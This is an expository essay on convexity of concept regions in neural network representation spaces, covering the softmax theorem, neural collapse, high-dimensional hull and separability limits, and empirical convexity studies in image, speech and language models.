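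High-dimensional data can also contain hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) drew random points from a bell-shaped distribution in 300 dimensions and found that almost all distances between them were close to 25 and none was below 20. They explain that if all points are about equally far apart, a point slightly closer to the centre becomes the nearest neighbour of many others without resembling them. In the graph, a cat that is a hub could provide a shortcut between many pairs of dogs and lower the dogs' score.

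Researchers measure hubness by counting how often each point appears in other points' lists of nearest neighbours. The k-skewness is the skewness of these counts, which is 0 if they are symmetric around their average and large if a few points have very high counts. The Robin Hood score is the share of list entries that would have to be reassigned to other points to make all counts equal. For example, if four points each list two neighbours, there are eight entries. If the counts are 3, 3, 1 and 1, two entries have to be reassigned to make every count 2, so the score is 2/8 = 0.25. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of how people describe piano performances, treats a skewness above 1 or a Robin Hood score above 0.25 as significant hubness.

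Tětková and colleagues found generally low hubness and did not correct for it, because a correction could have distorted the scores. This may not hold for large language models. Nielsen and colleagues examined five of these, with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and found strong hubness when they compared the last-layer activations of text passages by Euclidean distance. The hubs were unrelated in meaning to the passages around them. Anyone who calculates graph scores for such a model should therefore check for hubs first.

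### Related measures

Another common measure of a representation space is its intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the data. A thin thread through a 768-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, whether it is straight or tangled. In the journal supplement, Tětková and colleagues report correlations of 0.09, −0.07 and 0.04 between three estimates of intrinsic dimension and the graph scores of 1,000 classes of photographs. They conclude that convexity is a distinct property. But the three estimates also had almost no correlation with each other (between −0.03 and 0.01), although all are supposed to measure the same thing, so they may have been too noisy to reveal a relationship with convexity.

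*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes analyzing a network by which of its neurons are active. In a ReLU network, each combination of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a convex piece of the representation space, called a polytope. Within each polytope, the rest of the network acts as a single affine map. The number of neurons that are active for one input but not for another indicates how differently the network treats the two. Black and colleagues found slightly more polytope boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class.

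This count measures how spread out a class is but not whether other classes lie in between. In an invented example in the journal supplement, the relevant layer has three neurons. Zebra images differ by 1.8 neurons and have a graph score of 1, so the class is spread over several polytopes with no other class in between. Elephant images differ by 3 neurons and have a graph score of 0.5.

Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, follow a straight line between two inputs and count the neurons whose on/off state differs from their state at the start. If this count falls, the network has folded the space, bringing points farther along the line closer to the starting point. This measure of how a network bends straight lines uses no class labels, so it doesn't show whether the bends separate members of the same concept.

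## Convexity that follows from a network's design

Some of the convexity in a neural network follows from its design, whatever the network has learned. Most classifiers end with a linear layer that computes one score for each class and a softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities. This design makes every decision region convex in the space of the last hidden layer, so a perfect Euclidean convexity score there is no evidence about the concepts.

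### The output layer

Let x be the activation vector that enters the linear layer. The score of class k is

a_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k,

where w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant called the bias. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all classes. A higher score always gives a higher probability, so the network picks the class with the highest score.

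Suppose the network classifies both x and y as dogs. At any point on the line between them,

a_k(tx + (1 − t)y) = t · a_k(x) + (1 − t) · a_k(y), with t between 0 and 1.

At any point between x and y, each class's score is therefore a weighted average of its scores at x and y, with the same weights for every class. "Dog" has the highest score at both ends, so it also has the highest score everywhere between them. For example, if the scores for dog, wolf and lorry are 5, 3 and 1 at x and 4, 1 and 3 at y, they are 4.5, 2 and 2 halfway between. Tětková and colleagues prove this for a layer without biases, but the proof also works with biases.

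The proof doesn't depend on what the classes are. If developers trained a network to sort photographs by whether their file numbers were odd or even, its two decision regions would be convex in the last hidden layer, however badly it did the task. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. Gärdenfors meant the convexity criterion to exclude arbitrary groupings, but it doesn't exclude any when applied to decision regions in this layer.

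These regions are close relatives of the Voronoi cells that Gärdenfors derives from prototypes. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, show that choosing the highest of several linear scores is the same as choosing the class with the smallest value of

|x − w_k|² − (|w_k|² + 2b_k).

The weights w_k act as a prototype, and the term in brackets is a constant offset for each class. In the earlier example of the fox and the dog, multiplying the distances by unequal factors produced a curved boundary. Subtracting a constant from a squared distance only shifts a flat boundary, so the regions remain convex. But such a "prototype" need not be a typical instance of its class, or even belong to it. For example, suppose x is a single number, and one class has a weight and bias of 0 while another has a weight and bias of 1. The second class has the higher score wherever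 x + 1 > 0, which includes the first class's prototype at 0.

### Regions without limits

If the output layer has no biases, multiplying an activation vector by a positive number multiplies every score by that number and leaves their order unchanged. Each decision region is therefore a cone, meaning that if it contains a point, it contains the whole ray from the origin through that point. Wu and Papyan note in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) that many language models have no biases in their output layer.

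Biases can make a region finite. If three classes on a line have the scores −x, x and 1, the third wins only between −1 and 1. If its bias were 0 instead of 1, it would win nowhere.

A cone is convex, but it doesn't fit the usual picture of a concept, with typical members in the middle and doubtful ones near the edge. The cone for "dog" includes vectors a thousand times longer than any a real photograph produces, and the network classifies these as dogs with even more confidence.

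Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, built a network that represents each concept as a bell curve with a learned centre and width. It learns from pictures of coloured shapes labelled by colour, size, shape and position. Each of these domains has its own axis, and each label, such as "red", has a curve on that axis. The points where a bell curve exceeds any given height form a single interval, so the convexity of these graded concepts is built into the model. The arrangement of the colours is more of a finding, since the learned curves reproduced the order of the colour spectrum. A label's decision region, where its curve is the highest, can still fail to be convex, because a wide curve can be higher than a narrow one on both sides of the narrow curve's peak.

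### ReLU units and attention

Earlier layers have no such guarantee, although some of their components favour convexity. Each ReLU neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary, and these boundaries cut the space into the convex polytopes described earlier. Within each polytope, the network is affine up to the softmax, so the part of the polytope assigned to any one class is convex.

A complete decision region is a union of such parts, and it can have almost any shape. For example, suppose two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the network outputs "yes" if their sum exceeds 1. The "yes" region consists of the numbers below −1 and above 1. It becomes convex in the space of the two neurons, as in the earlier example of a layer that squares its input. The inputs −2 and 2 become the points (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the network also classifies their midpoint (1, 1) as "yes". No input can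 produce that midpoint, because the two neurons are never active together. Convexity in a late layer may therefore partly concern points that no input can produce.

Lewandowski and colleagues give an exact condition for convexity in a single layer whose boundaries run through the entire input space. They label each piece with a string of ones and zeros for active and inactive neurons. A union of pieces is convex if and only if it contains every existing piece that lies on a shortest route between two of its members, where each step switches one neuron. For instance, two perpendicular boundaries in a plane create the pieces 00, 01, 10 and 11. The union of 00 and 01 is a half-plane, which is convex. Adding 10 makes the union L-shaped, and it fails the condition because one of the two shortest routes from 01 to 10 passes through 11, which is not in the union.

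Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, a head computes a weight for every word it can draw on and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those words. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so the output lies in the convex hull of the vectors. If the network adds the outputs of several heads, the possible results form a Minkowski sum, which is also convex.

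Tětková and colleagues list attention among the mechanisms that could promote convexity, but the link is weak. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from a single text, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors, whereas the convexity of a concept concerns points between two different inputs. Both the weights and the vectors change from one input to the next, so averaging doesn't guarantee that a point between two instances of a concept is also an instance.

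### Neural collapse

Training can also produce convexity. For *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the activation vectors of each class shrank towards their average. The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre, and the angles between them became equal and as large as possible. These angles are 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. The output layer's weights lined up with the averages, and the networks came to choose the class whose average was nearest.

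This phenomenon, called neural collapse, turns the last hidden layer into a Voronoi tessellation with the class averages as prototypes. Softmax alone doesn't guarantee a high graph convexity score, but neural collapse raises it. If every class is a tight cluster of more than ten images, the ten nearest neighbours of each image belong to its own class, so no path between two images of the same class can pass through another class.

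But full collapse would make the layer a poor conceptual space, because distances between classes would no longer represent dissimilarity. Although the classes would be convex, their averages would all be equally far apart, so dogs would be as far from wolves as from lorries.

In practice, collapse is often incomplete. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a network that collapsed on its training images but not on test images, and several settings in which more collapse on the training data accompanied worse test performance. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* concludes that measurements of trained networks don't support full collapse. Convexity scores computed on training images could therefore reflect how thoroughly a network has fitted those images.

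Language models are further from collapse. Wu and Papyan trained hundreds of small language models on simple stories and treated each of the 29,233 possible next tokens (words or word fragments) as a class. The models had at most 1,024 dimensions, too few for the averages of that many classes to be at equal angles to each other. With larger models and longer training, the vectors for each token varied less, and the output layer's predictions matched the nearest-average rule more often, but its weights did not line up with the averages.

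In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) measured 14 larger models. In 13 of them, between 79% and 91% of the variance was among vectors with the same next token, and in the other it was 69%. Abrahao argues that this spread stores information about the context. If two texts both continue with "dog" but "cat" is a likely alternative in only one of them, the model needs different vectors for the two. A proof for the binary case shows that some spread is unavoidable when the choice within a category depends on context. Convexity based on nearest averages therefore describes heavily trained image classifiers better than language models, while the softmax theorem applies to both.

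### Convex hulls in many dimensions

One test of convexity is to build the convex hull of all dog photographs in a representation space and check whether it contains any cat photographs. This test works well for colours in three dimensions, but almost any grouping passes it in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

Two points span a line and three span a plane, so 50 points span at most 49 dimensions. In a 768-dimensional space, their convex hull has no volume, and a point in general position has probability 0 of lying exactly in it. Any 50 photographs drawn at random would therefore pass the test, just as 50 photographs of dogs would.

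Larger samples don't solve the problem. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 768 dimensions, that is roughly 5 × 10¹¹² points.

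They also tested real photographs, using a network with a 512-dimensional representation space and a single hull around a million training images from all classes. To make the test easier, they kept only a few randomly chosen dimensions.

| Dimensions kept | Test images inside the hull, untrained network | Test images inside the hull, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | 30% | 26% |
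| 30 | 3% | 1% |

Test images fell inside the hull no more often in the trained network than in the untrained one, so the emptiness of the hull has little to do with learning. Handwritten digits were a partial exception, because with 30 dimensions, 14% of the test images were inside the hull in the trained network and none in the untrained one.

Balestriero and colleagues add that the problem remains even if the data lie on a curve or surface. It depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, and a winding curve can extend into every dimension. The Euclidean convexity score avoids this problem because the network can classify the points between two images whether or not any real image is there.

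### Linear separability

Another possible test is whether a flat boundary can separate all dogs from all cats. This test is stricter, because the two hulls must not overlap at all. The two pairs of opposite colours in the earlier example pass the hull test but fail this one.

Thomas Cover worked out how often points with arbitrary labels pass this test. As Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, explain, the number of ways to divide N points in M dimensions into two labelled classes with a flat boundary through the origin is

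C(N, M) = 2 · Σ (from k = 0 to M − 1) of (N − 1 choose k),

if the points are in general position, which here means that any M of them are linearly independent. A boundary that need not pass through the origin counts as one extra dimension. For four points in a plane, M is therefore 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. For the four colours, the missing two are those that group opposite colours together.

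*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains the formula by adding one point at a time. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three points in a plane. Lines through a fourth point can still produce six of these eight. Moving such a line slightly puts the fourth point on either side, so these six labellings become twelve. Each of the other two allows only one label for the fourth point, so the total is 14.

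If the number of points N is no greater than the number of dimensions M, every labelling is separable. At N = 2M, exactly half of the labellings are separable, and when M is large the share drops quickly from almost all to almost none around that point. With 768 dimensions and a boundary that need not pass through the origin, any labelling of up to 769 points is separable, as are half of the labellings of 1,538 points. A flat boundary that separates 50 dogs from 50 cats is therefore no evidence about dogs or cats, because every way of dividing the same 100 photographs into two groups has a flat boundary that separates them.

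The threshold is lower if the points aren't in general position, a case that *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) examines. If all activation vectors lie in a flat 100-dimensional part of the space, half of the labellings are separable at about 202 points. The threshold is also calculated for labels assigned by fair coin toss. A class of 50 photographs among thousands of others is easier to separate than an even division, so separability can remain uninformative in much larger samples.

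### Controls for a fair test

A test can support the convexity criterion only if arbitrary concepts could fail it. Researchers therefore need to measure convexity in layers before the last one, on data the network has not trained on. The test may still be too easy to pass in a layer just before the last, since each transformer block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Researchers also need to compare the results with those for shuffled labels and for arbitrary concepts that a network has learned.

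| Control | Explanation it tests | Use by Tětková and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | The output layer makes every class convex | Yes |
| Held-out data | The network has fitted its training examples | Yes, including photographs, spoken digits and blood cells |
| Shuffled labels | Any grouping of this size would score as high | For the graph score only |
| Learned arbitrary concepts | Training makes any class convex | No |

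Shuffling the labels after training is a weak control, because the network has never learned the shuffled classes. A better control would be to fine-tune one copy of a network to recognize dogs and another to recognize an odd mixture, such as half the dog breeds and half the lorries. If the two classes were the same size and the networks were equally accurate, similar convexity scores in the earlier layers would mean that fine-tuning makes any class convex, while higher scores for dogs would support Gärdenfors.

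An experiment in the journal supplement comes closest to comparing different groupings. Tětková and colleagues clustered 5,000 photographs from 100 classes in 24 ways and calculated each cluster's graph score. Clusters that matched the human classes more closely had higher normalized convexity, with a correlation of 0.91 on one measure of agreement. But the clusters are not arbitrary alternatives to the human classes, because the clustering methods group photographs by their positions in the same space, and some methods produce convex cells by design.

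Researchers, including Abrahao, had found that categories in language models were hundreds of times better separated than shuffled ones. Abrahao then compared the models with random point clouds that had the same covariance, and thus the same spread in every direction. These clouds reproduced most of the separation, and the real models exceeded them by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75. That factor is a lower limit, because the comparison is deliberately strict and the categories themselves contribute to the covariance. The same method would suit the clusters of photographs.

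Jensen writes that pretraining leads to convex regions. Researchers would also need scores from untrained networks to establish this, but Tětková and colleagues compare pretrained networks with fine-tuned ones.

*Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (2024) and Dorszewski and colleagues both calculate graph scores for the classes that people assigned, so the softmax theorem doesn't directly apply to them. But these classes differ from the network's own only where the network makes mistakes. The fine-tuned network for spoken digits in Tětková and colleagues' study was 99.89% accurate, so the two sets of labels would differ for only about 7 of the 6,000 test recordings. In that network's last layer, the human classes are therefore almost exactly the regions that softmax makes convex.

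## Measured convexity in image, sound and text classifiers

The output layer guarantees convex classes only in the space directly before it. In the input space, a photograph is a point with one coordinate for each colour value of each pixel, and nothing in a network's design makes classes convex there. Researchers examined this space some years before anyone measured convexity in the hidden layers.

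### Image classes in pixel space

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) looked for paths that connect two images of the same class, as assigned by a network, without leaving that class. Their algorithm starts with the straight line between the images. If part of the line lies in another class, the algorithm moves the midpoint by the smallest amount that puts it in the right class, then repeats the procedure on each half of the new path.

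They tried this on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some pairs were two photographs. In others, one image was an adversarial example (a picture of something else, altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it) or random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for all 1,000 pairs of each kind. The paths had ten corners on average but were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line.

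The classes therefore seem to be connected, but they are not convex. A convex class would contain every mixture of its images. In three other networks, a random mixture of two images from the same class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, and mixtures of more images, up to eight, stayed much less often.

Connectedness in pixel space is weak evidence of a human-like concept. The region for "puma" contains both photographs of pumas and noise altered so that the classifier labels it "puma", and a path connects the two. The detours can probably be so short because a tiny change can move an image into a different class, which is also why adversarial examples exist. A lack of convexity in pixel space doesn't count against Gärdenfors's thesis, because the thesis is about spaces where distance represents dissimilarity. Pixel space is not such a space, since the image halfway between two photographs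 of pumas is a double exposure of both.

### Five kinds of data

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex conceptual regions in deep network representations*, looked for convexity in the hidden layers instead. This was the first version of a study later published in *Nature Communications*. It covered five networks, each pretrained on unlabelled data and then fine-tuned. The speech network had learned from 960 hours of recordings, and the activity network from 700,000 days of wrist-sensor data. The study included the classes that the networks were fine-tuned to recognize, as well as concepts that were not fine-tuning targets.

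| Data | Network | Classes for fine-tuning | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 56 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 47 textures, 9 colours |
| Wrist-sensor recordings | Network with 21 convolutional layers | 4 levels of activity | 10 groups of activities |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 spoken digits | 12 speakers, 20 phonemes |
| Text | RoBERTa | Positive or negative sentiment | 12 emotions |
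| Brain scans | Masked autoencoder | Gender of the person | 13 brain regions |

The 56 image classes are the ones in the convexity measurement. The network itself learned to tell all 1,000 apart.

In the pretrained image network, the graph convexity score of the classes increased from the first layer to the last, although the network had not been trained on their labels. The score for textures and colours rose in the first half of the network and fell in the second. Fine-tuning raised both scores, even though it did not train the network to classify textures or colours. To make the test harder, the researchers added 5,600 photographs of places, none of which belonged to any of the classes or concepts, so that a path could leave a class without entering another. The results were similar without these photographs.

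Fine-tuning made some concepts less convex. When the speech network was fine-tuned to recognize spoken digits, the convexity score fell for speakers but rose for phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. Telling "five" from "nine" requires information about the sounds but not about the speaker.

These scores used human-assigned labels. A revised preprint used the networks' own predictions instead, added the Euclidean convexity score, and covered all 1,000 image classes. It also replaced sentiment with 20 newsgroup topics, and replaced brain scans with images of eight types of blood cell.

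In the journal version, Tětková and colleagues report that convexity increases across the layers of every model and is higher after fine-tuning. They reported exceptions to this pattern in the first version, but the two versions don't conflict, because the exceptions were for other concepts and the journal result is about the decision regions of the trained classes. In the first version they also reported a problem with hubs in the last layer of the fine-tuned image network, but they report no such problem in the journal supplement.

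### Graph scores below 100% in the last layer

For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% in the pretrained network and 98.9% in the fine-tuned one. The Euclidean score necessarily reached 100% in the last layer. Corrected for chance (12.5% with eight classes), the graph scores are about 75% and 99%. Fine-tuning thus removed nearly all violations on shortest paths, although straight lines already had none in the pretrained network.

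One explanation is that a class forms separate clusters. Tětková and colleagues plotted the activity network's last layer in two dimensions and found that sedentary behaviour and vigorous activity each occupied several clusters, even after fine-tuning. This is plausible because sitting at a desk and sitting in a car produce different wrist movements. But the plotting method, t-SNE, can separate points that are close together in the full space, so the plots are only suggestive.

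The newsgroup posts suggest another explanation. Some topics are so closely related that their posts lie next to each other, and a shortest path between two posts on one topic may run through a post on the other. This can happen even if each topic forms a single convex region. Suppose dogs lie above the horizontal axis and wolves below it, with two dogs at (0, 0.1) and (2, 0.1) and a wolf at (1, −0.1). If we link each animal only to its nearest neighbour, the path from one dog to the other goes through the wolf, so the pair scores 0 even though the straight line between the dogs stays in the dog region.

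The scores in this section come from one group, at the Technical University of Denmark. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) examines a related question in text classifiers, but it calculates neither convexity score, so it is not a replication. It uses Mapper, a method that sorts nearby points into overlapping clusters and links the clusters that share points. After fine-tuning, each group of linked clusters contained fewer texts with conflicting labels, and neighbouring clusters agreed more often. The texts of one class still lay in disconnected areas, and the study concludes that fine-tuning organises the space "without enforcing global convexity". That conclusion is right about where the texts are, but the decision regions could still be convex, because the network may assign the empty space between two areas to the same class.

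### Words, speakers and shorter speech models

*Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* examines in more detail how convexity depends on the task. Three members of the Danish group studied seven speech networks with 12 or 24 layers, using short recordings of single words. They measured the graph scores of 35 words, 388 speakers and 17 phonemes, for which chance levels are about 3%, 0.3% and 6% respectively.

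In most of the pretrained networks, words became more convex from layer to layer, while speakers became less so. Phonemes changed little and had lower convexity scores than either. In wav2vec 2.0, however, the convexity of words peaked at layer 8 and then fell back to the level of the early layers. The other networks may have retained information about words through the last layer because they were pretrained to predict more abstract categories, whereas wav2vec 2.0 was pretrained to predict units of sound.

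The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of each network to recognize words and another to recognize speakers. In the later layers of the word copies, the score for words came close to 100% and the score for speakers dropped sharply. The reverse happened in the speaker copies. Phonemes became more convex in the word copies and less convex in the speaker copies. One large network recognized speakers with only 69.6% accuracy, and its score for speakers was also lower.

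The same kind of recording can be grouped by word or by speaker, and the grouping that became convex was the one the network had to learn. A concept's convexity in a fine-tuned network therefore depends heavily on the training task and can't be a fixed sign of how natural the concept is. But both groupings are natural to people, who recognize words and voices easily, so the experiment doesn't replace the control described earlier, which uses learned arbitrary concepts.

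Convexity scores levelled off early, about halfway through the networks for words and after four or five layers for speakers. If later layers add no convexity, they may be unnecessary. To test this, the researchers deleted all layers after the one where the pretrained network's score peaked or stopped rising noticeably, then fine-tuned the shortened networks. They kept 8 of 12 layers or 15 of 24 for words, and only 2 of 12 or 4 of 24 for speakers.

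For words, accuracy fell by an average of 0.25%, and the time needed to process a recording fell by about a quarter. For speakers, accuracy rose in six of the seven networks and processing time fell by almost 60%. The largest gain, from 69.6% to 96.4%, was in the network whose full version had learned badly. Excluding that network, the average gain was 1.2%.

The convexity score may have contributed little to these savings. The rule chose the same cut for every network of a given size and task, so a fixed rule such as "keep the first two thirds of the layers for word recognition" would have worked equally well. When the researchers cut the 12-layer networks at other points, keeping 8 layers worked best for three of the four networks and keeping 10 worked best for the other. But networks with 4 or 6 layers still recognized 96% to 98% of the words, and those with 2 layers recognized more than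 92%. Even without any transformer layers, accuracy was 70% to 80%. The researchers did not try other cuts for speaker recognition, where the gains were largest. They also trained the shortened networks with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step), which could explain part of their advantage.

### Convexity and human judgments of similarity

Jensen quotes the leader of the 2023 study, Lars Kai Hansen, who calls convexity "surprisingly common in deep networks". Lenka Tětková, its first author, adds that the findings bring researchers closer to machines that "think" in ways more like our own. But a class can be convex in a space whose distances are nothing like human judgements of similarity. For example, if apples, lemons, cars and aeroplanes each form a tight cluster, all four classes are convex whether the apples are next to the lemons or next to the cars.

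Dorszewski and colleagues tested whether more convex representations also match human similarity judgments better. They used THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 images of 1,854 kinds of object, for which people have made over 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments. Each time, a person saw three images and picked the one least like the others. For a network, the researchers found the two images whose activation vectors were closest in direction and counted the third as the odd one out. Random guesses would agree with people 33.3% of the time. People agree with each other 67.2% of the time, which is about the most a network could achieve.

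The convexity measurement used 27 broad categories, such as fruit and vehicles, that people had created by sorting the objects. Each category had 100 images. The networks had learned to name much narrower classes. The output layer ensures that each narrow class is convex in the last layer, but not that a union of these classes is convex. High scores for the broad categories would therefore be more informative than high scores for the narrow ones. With 27 categories, the score expected by chance is 3.7%.

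The study covered three types of vision transformer, ViT, BEiT and data2vec, in two sizes each. ViT had learned from labelled images, while the other two had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images or of their representations. The researchers compared all six with versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Layer | Convexity, pretrained | Convexity, fine-tuned | Agreement, pretrained | Agreement, fine-tuned |
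|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 15% | 38% | 38% |
| Middle | 43% | 48% | 43% | 45% |
| Last | 42% | 69% | 38% | 38% |

Convexity and agreement with people both rise in the first half of the models, where their correlation across layers is 0.91. This is limited evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that grow with depth would be correlated there. In the second half, the correlation falls to 0.4 for pretrained models and to −0.54 for fine-tuned ones, because convexity keeps rising in the fine-tuned models while agreement with people declines.

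In the last layer, fine-tuning raised convexity by an average of 26.9 percentage points and agreement by only 0.6. Agreement rose in some models and fell in others.

| Model | Convexity before and after fine-tuning | Agreement before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, base | 56.5% → 72.5% | 34.7% → 41.3% |
| ViT, large | 58.7% → 68.3% | 34.5% → 44.6% |
| BEiT, base | 20.5% → 64.8% | 37.0% → 38.4% |
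| BEiT, large | 20.2% → 71.7% | 37.0% → 36.3% |
| data2vec, base | 40.2% → 66.3% | 41.2% → 33.7% |
| data2vec, large | 57.7% → 71.8% | 41.8% → 35.3% |

In the clearest case, the smaller data2vec model, fine-tuning made the broad categories much more convex, but the model's agreement with people dropped almost to chance. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a classifier has to keep classes apart but doesn't need to preserve how similar they are. After full neural collapse, all classes would be equally far apart, so the distances between them couldn't be used to pick the odd one out of three different objects, except by chance. This explanation fits ViT less well, because its agreement with people increased.

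Fine-tuning made the 27 categories more convex, and because people created these categories, the models then grouped objects more as people do. But fine-tuning did not consistently make the arrangement of objects relative to each other more human-like. Gärdenfors's theory requires both, because a region counts as a concept only in a space whose distances represent dissimilarity.

### Changing the space to fit human judgments

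Dorszewski and colleagues also used the trained affine maps mentioned earlier to change agreement directly. In the last layer of the pretrained models, the maps raised agreement by an average of 13.7 points, and the graph score rose by 3.1 points, though it fell in one model, the larger ViT. In the fine-tuned models, agreement rose by 14.1 points but the graph score fell by 2.5.

The researchers regard the increase in convexity in pretrained models as a sign that better agreement causes higher convexity. The middle layers provide weaker evidence for this, because the maps there raised agreement by 9.7 points but convexity by only 0.4, and convexity fell in two of the six models and didn't change in another. Any causal effect would also apply only to the graph score, because an invertible affine map can't change the Euclidean convexity of a network's decision regions.

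The maps also show that a network can contain the relevant information even when agreement is low. In the smaller fine-tuned data2vec model, a change of coordinates alone raised agreement from 33.7% to 52.9%. The last layer still contained the information about human similarity, but the original distances did not reflect it.

The mapped spaces come closest to a test of Gärdenfors's thesis in these networks, because their distances have been fitted to human judgments. The graph score of the 27 categories in the last layer averaged about 45% in the mapped pretrained models and 67% in the mapped fine-tuned ones. Both are far above the 3.7% expected by chance, so the categories are much closer to convex than random groupings would be. Scores well below 100% don't refute the thesis, partly because neighbouring categories can lower the graph score even if every region is convex. The mapped spaces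 also fit human judgments incompletely, with average agreement of 51% to 52%, compared with 67% between people.

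## The shapes of concepts inside large models

Convexity scores suit networks with a fixed list of classes. Researchers who study large language models usually start instead from a hypothesis about a concept's shape in representation space, which may be a direction, a polytope, an intersection of half-spaces, a sum of mixtures or a circle. Some of these hypotheses imply that concepts are convex, others assume it, and the circle hypothesis appears to contradict it.

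### Directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is a direction in the representation space. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely. A vector represents "female rather than male" if adding any positive multiple of it to an activation vector makes words like "queen" more likely relative to "king", but doesn't affect unrelated choices, such as whether the next word is English or French. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a second part of the hypothesis, that a model's state at any moment is the sum of a few such directions from a very large set.

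A direction w gives each activation vector x a score w · x. To define a concept's region, we also need a threshold t that separates members from non-members. The region is then the set of points with w · x ≥ t. This is a half-space, like those whose overlap forms a Voronoi cell, and it is convex because any point between two members has a score between theirs, which is therefore at least t. A concept in the middle of a scale, such as "lukewarm", needs two thresholds and covers the slab between two parallel boundaries, which is also convex.

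The linear representation hypothesis therefore implies that a concept is convex once there is a threshold, but it also implies that the concept's negation is convex, which is more than Gärdenfors wants. The points outside a half-space form another half-space, so "not an animal" would be as convex as "animal". Like the cones in an output layer without biases, a half-space also has no centre, so no point is the most typical animal. Such a concept is convex but lacks the prototype structure that convexity was supposed to explain.

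### Categories as polytopes

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite in the way that "female" has "male". To deal with such concepts, Park and colleagues study the output layer of language models, which has one weight vector for each token. They first whiten the space, which means rescaling it so that these vectors vary equally in all directions. Whitening doesn't change the model's output as long as the activation vectors are rescaled to match.

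They then prove that if a perfect direction for "animal" exists, every animal word has the same dot product with it and, with a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of 0. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", steering the model towards animals would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". The value shared by the animal words gives the direction a length, so "animal" can be represented as a vector.

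A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, is defined as the convex hull of the vectors for its values. With four values it is usually a tetrahedron. These polytopes are unrelated to the regions that ReLU neurons divide a space into. Because they are convex by definition, finding them in a model is not evidence for Gärdenfors's claim that natural concepts are convex. The theorem about dot products is more relevant. Any point between two animal words has the same dot product with the vector for "animal" as they do, so no non-animal word can lie between them.

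The account also covers hierarchies. Steering towards "animal" should not affect whether the animal is a mammal or a bird, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" has to be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". For example, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with (2, 0, 0) is 0.

Park and colleagues tested this in the language models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that records which nouns and verbs are kinds of others. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words, then calculated that vector's dot products with the held-out members and with words outside the concept, scaled so that, in theory, members score 1 and other words score 0. The results were close to these values. When they shuffled which vector belonged to which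 word, the held-out members scored near 0 instead. This is evidence of a flat boundary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a boundary can separate almost any small set of words from the rest, but it would not also put new members of an arbitrary set on the right side.

They also calculated how adding a direction such as "plant to animal" to an activation vector changes the log-odds between pairs of words. The table shows the average change and the standard deviation.

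| Direction added | Change for that contrast | Contrast at a lower level | Change there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

A change of 5.1 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The averages for the lower-level contrasts are close to 0, as predicted, but the standard deviations are large enough that the odds for individual pairs often change by a factor of 3 or more. The test also adds less than it seems to, because the preceding text cancels out of the calculation. The table therefore describes the positions of the word vectors, not how a model behaves in a particular context.

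### The same patterns in nonsense

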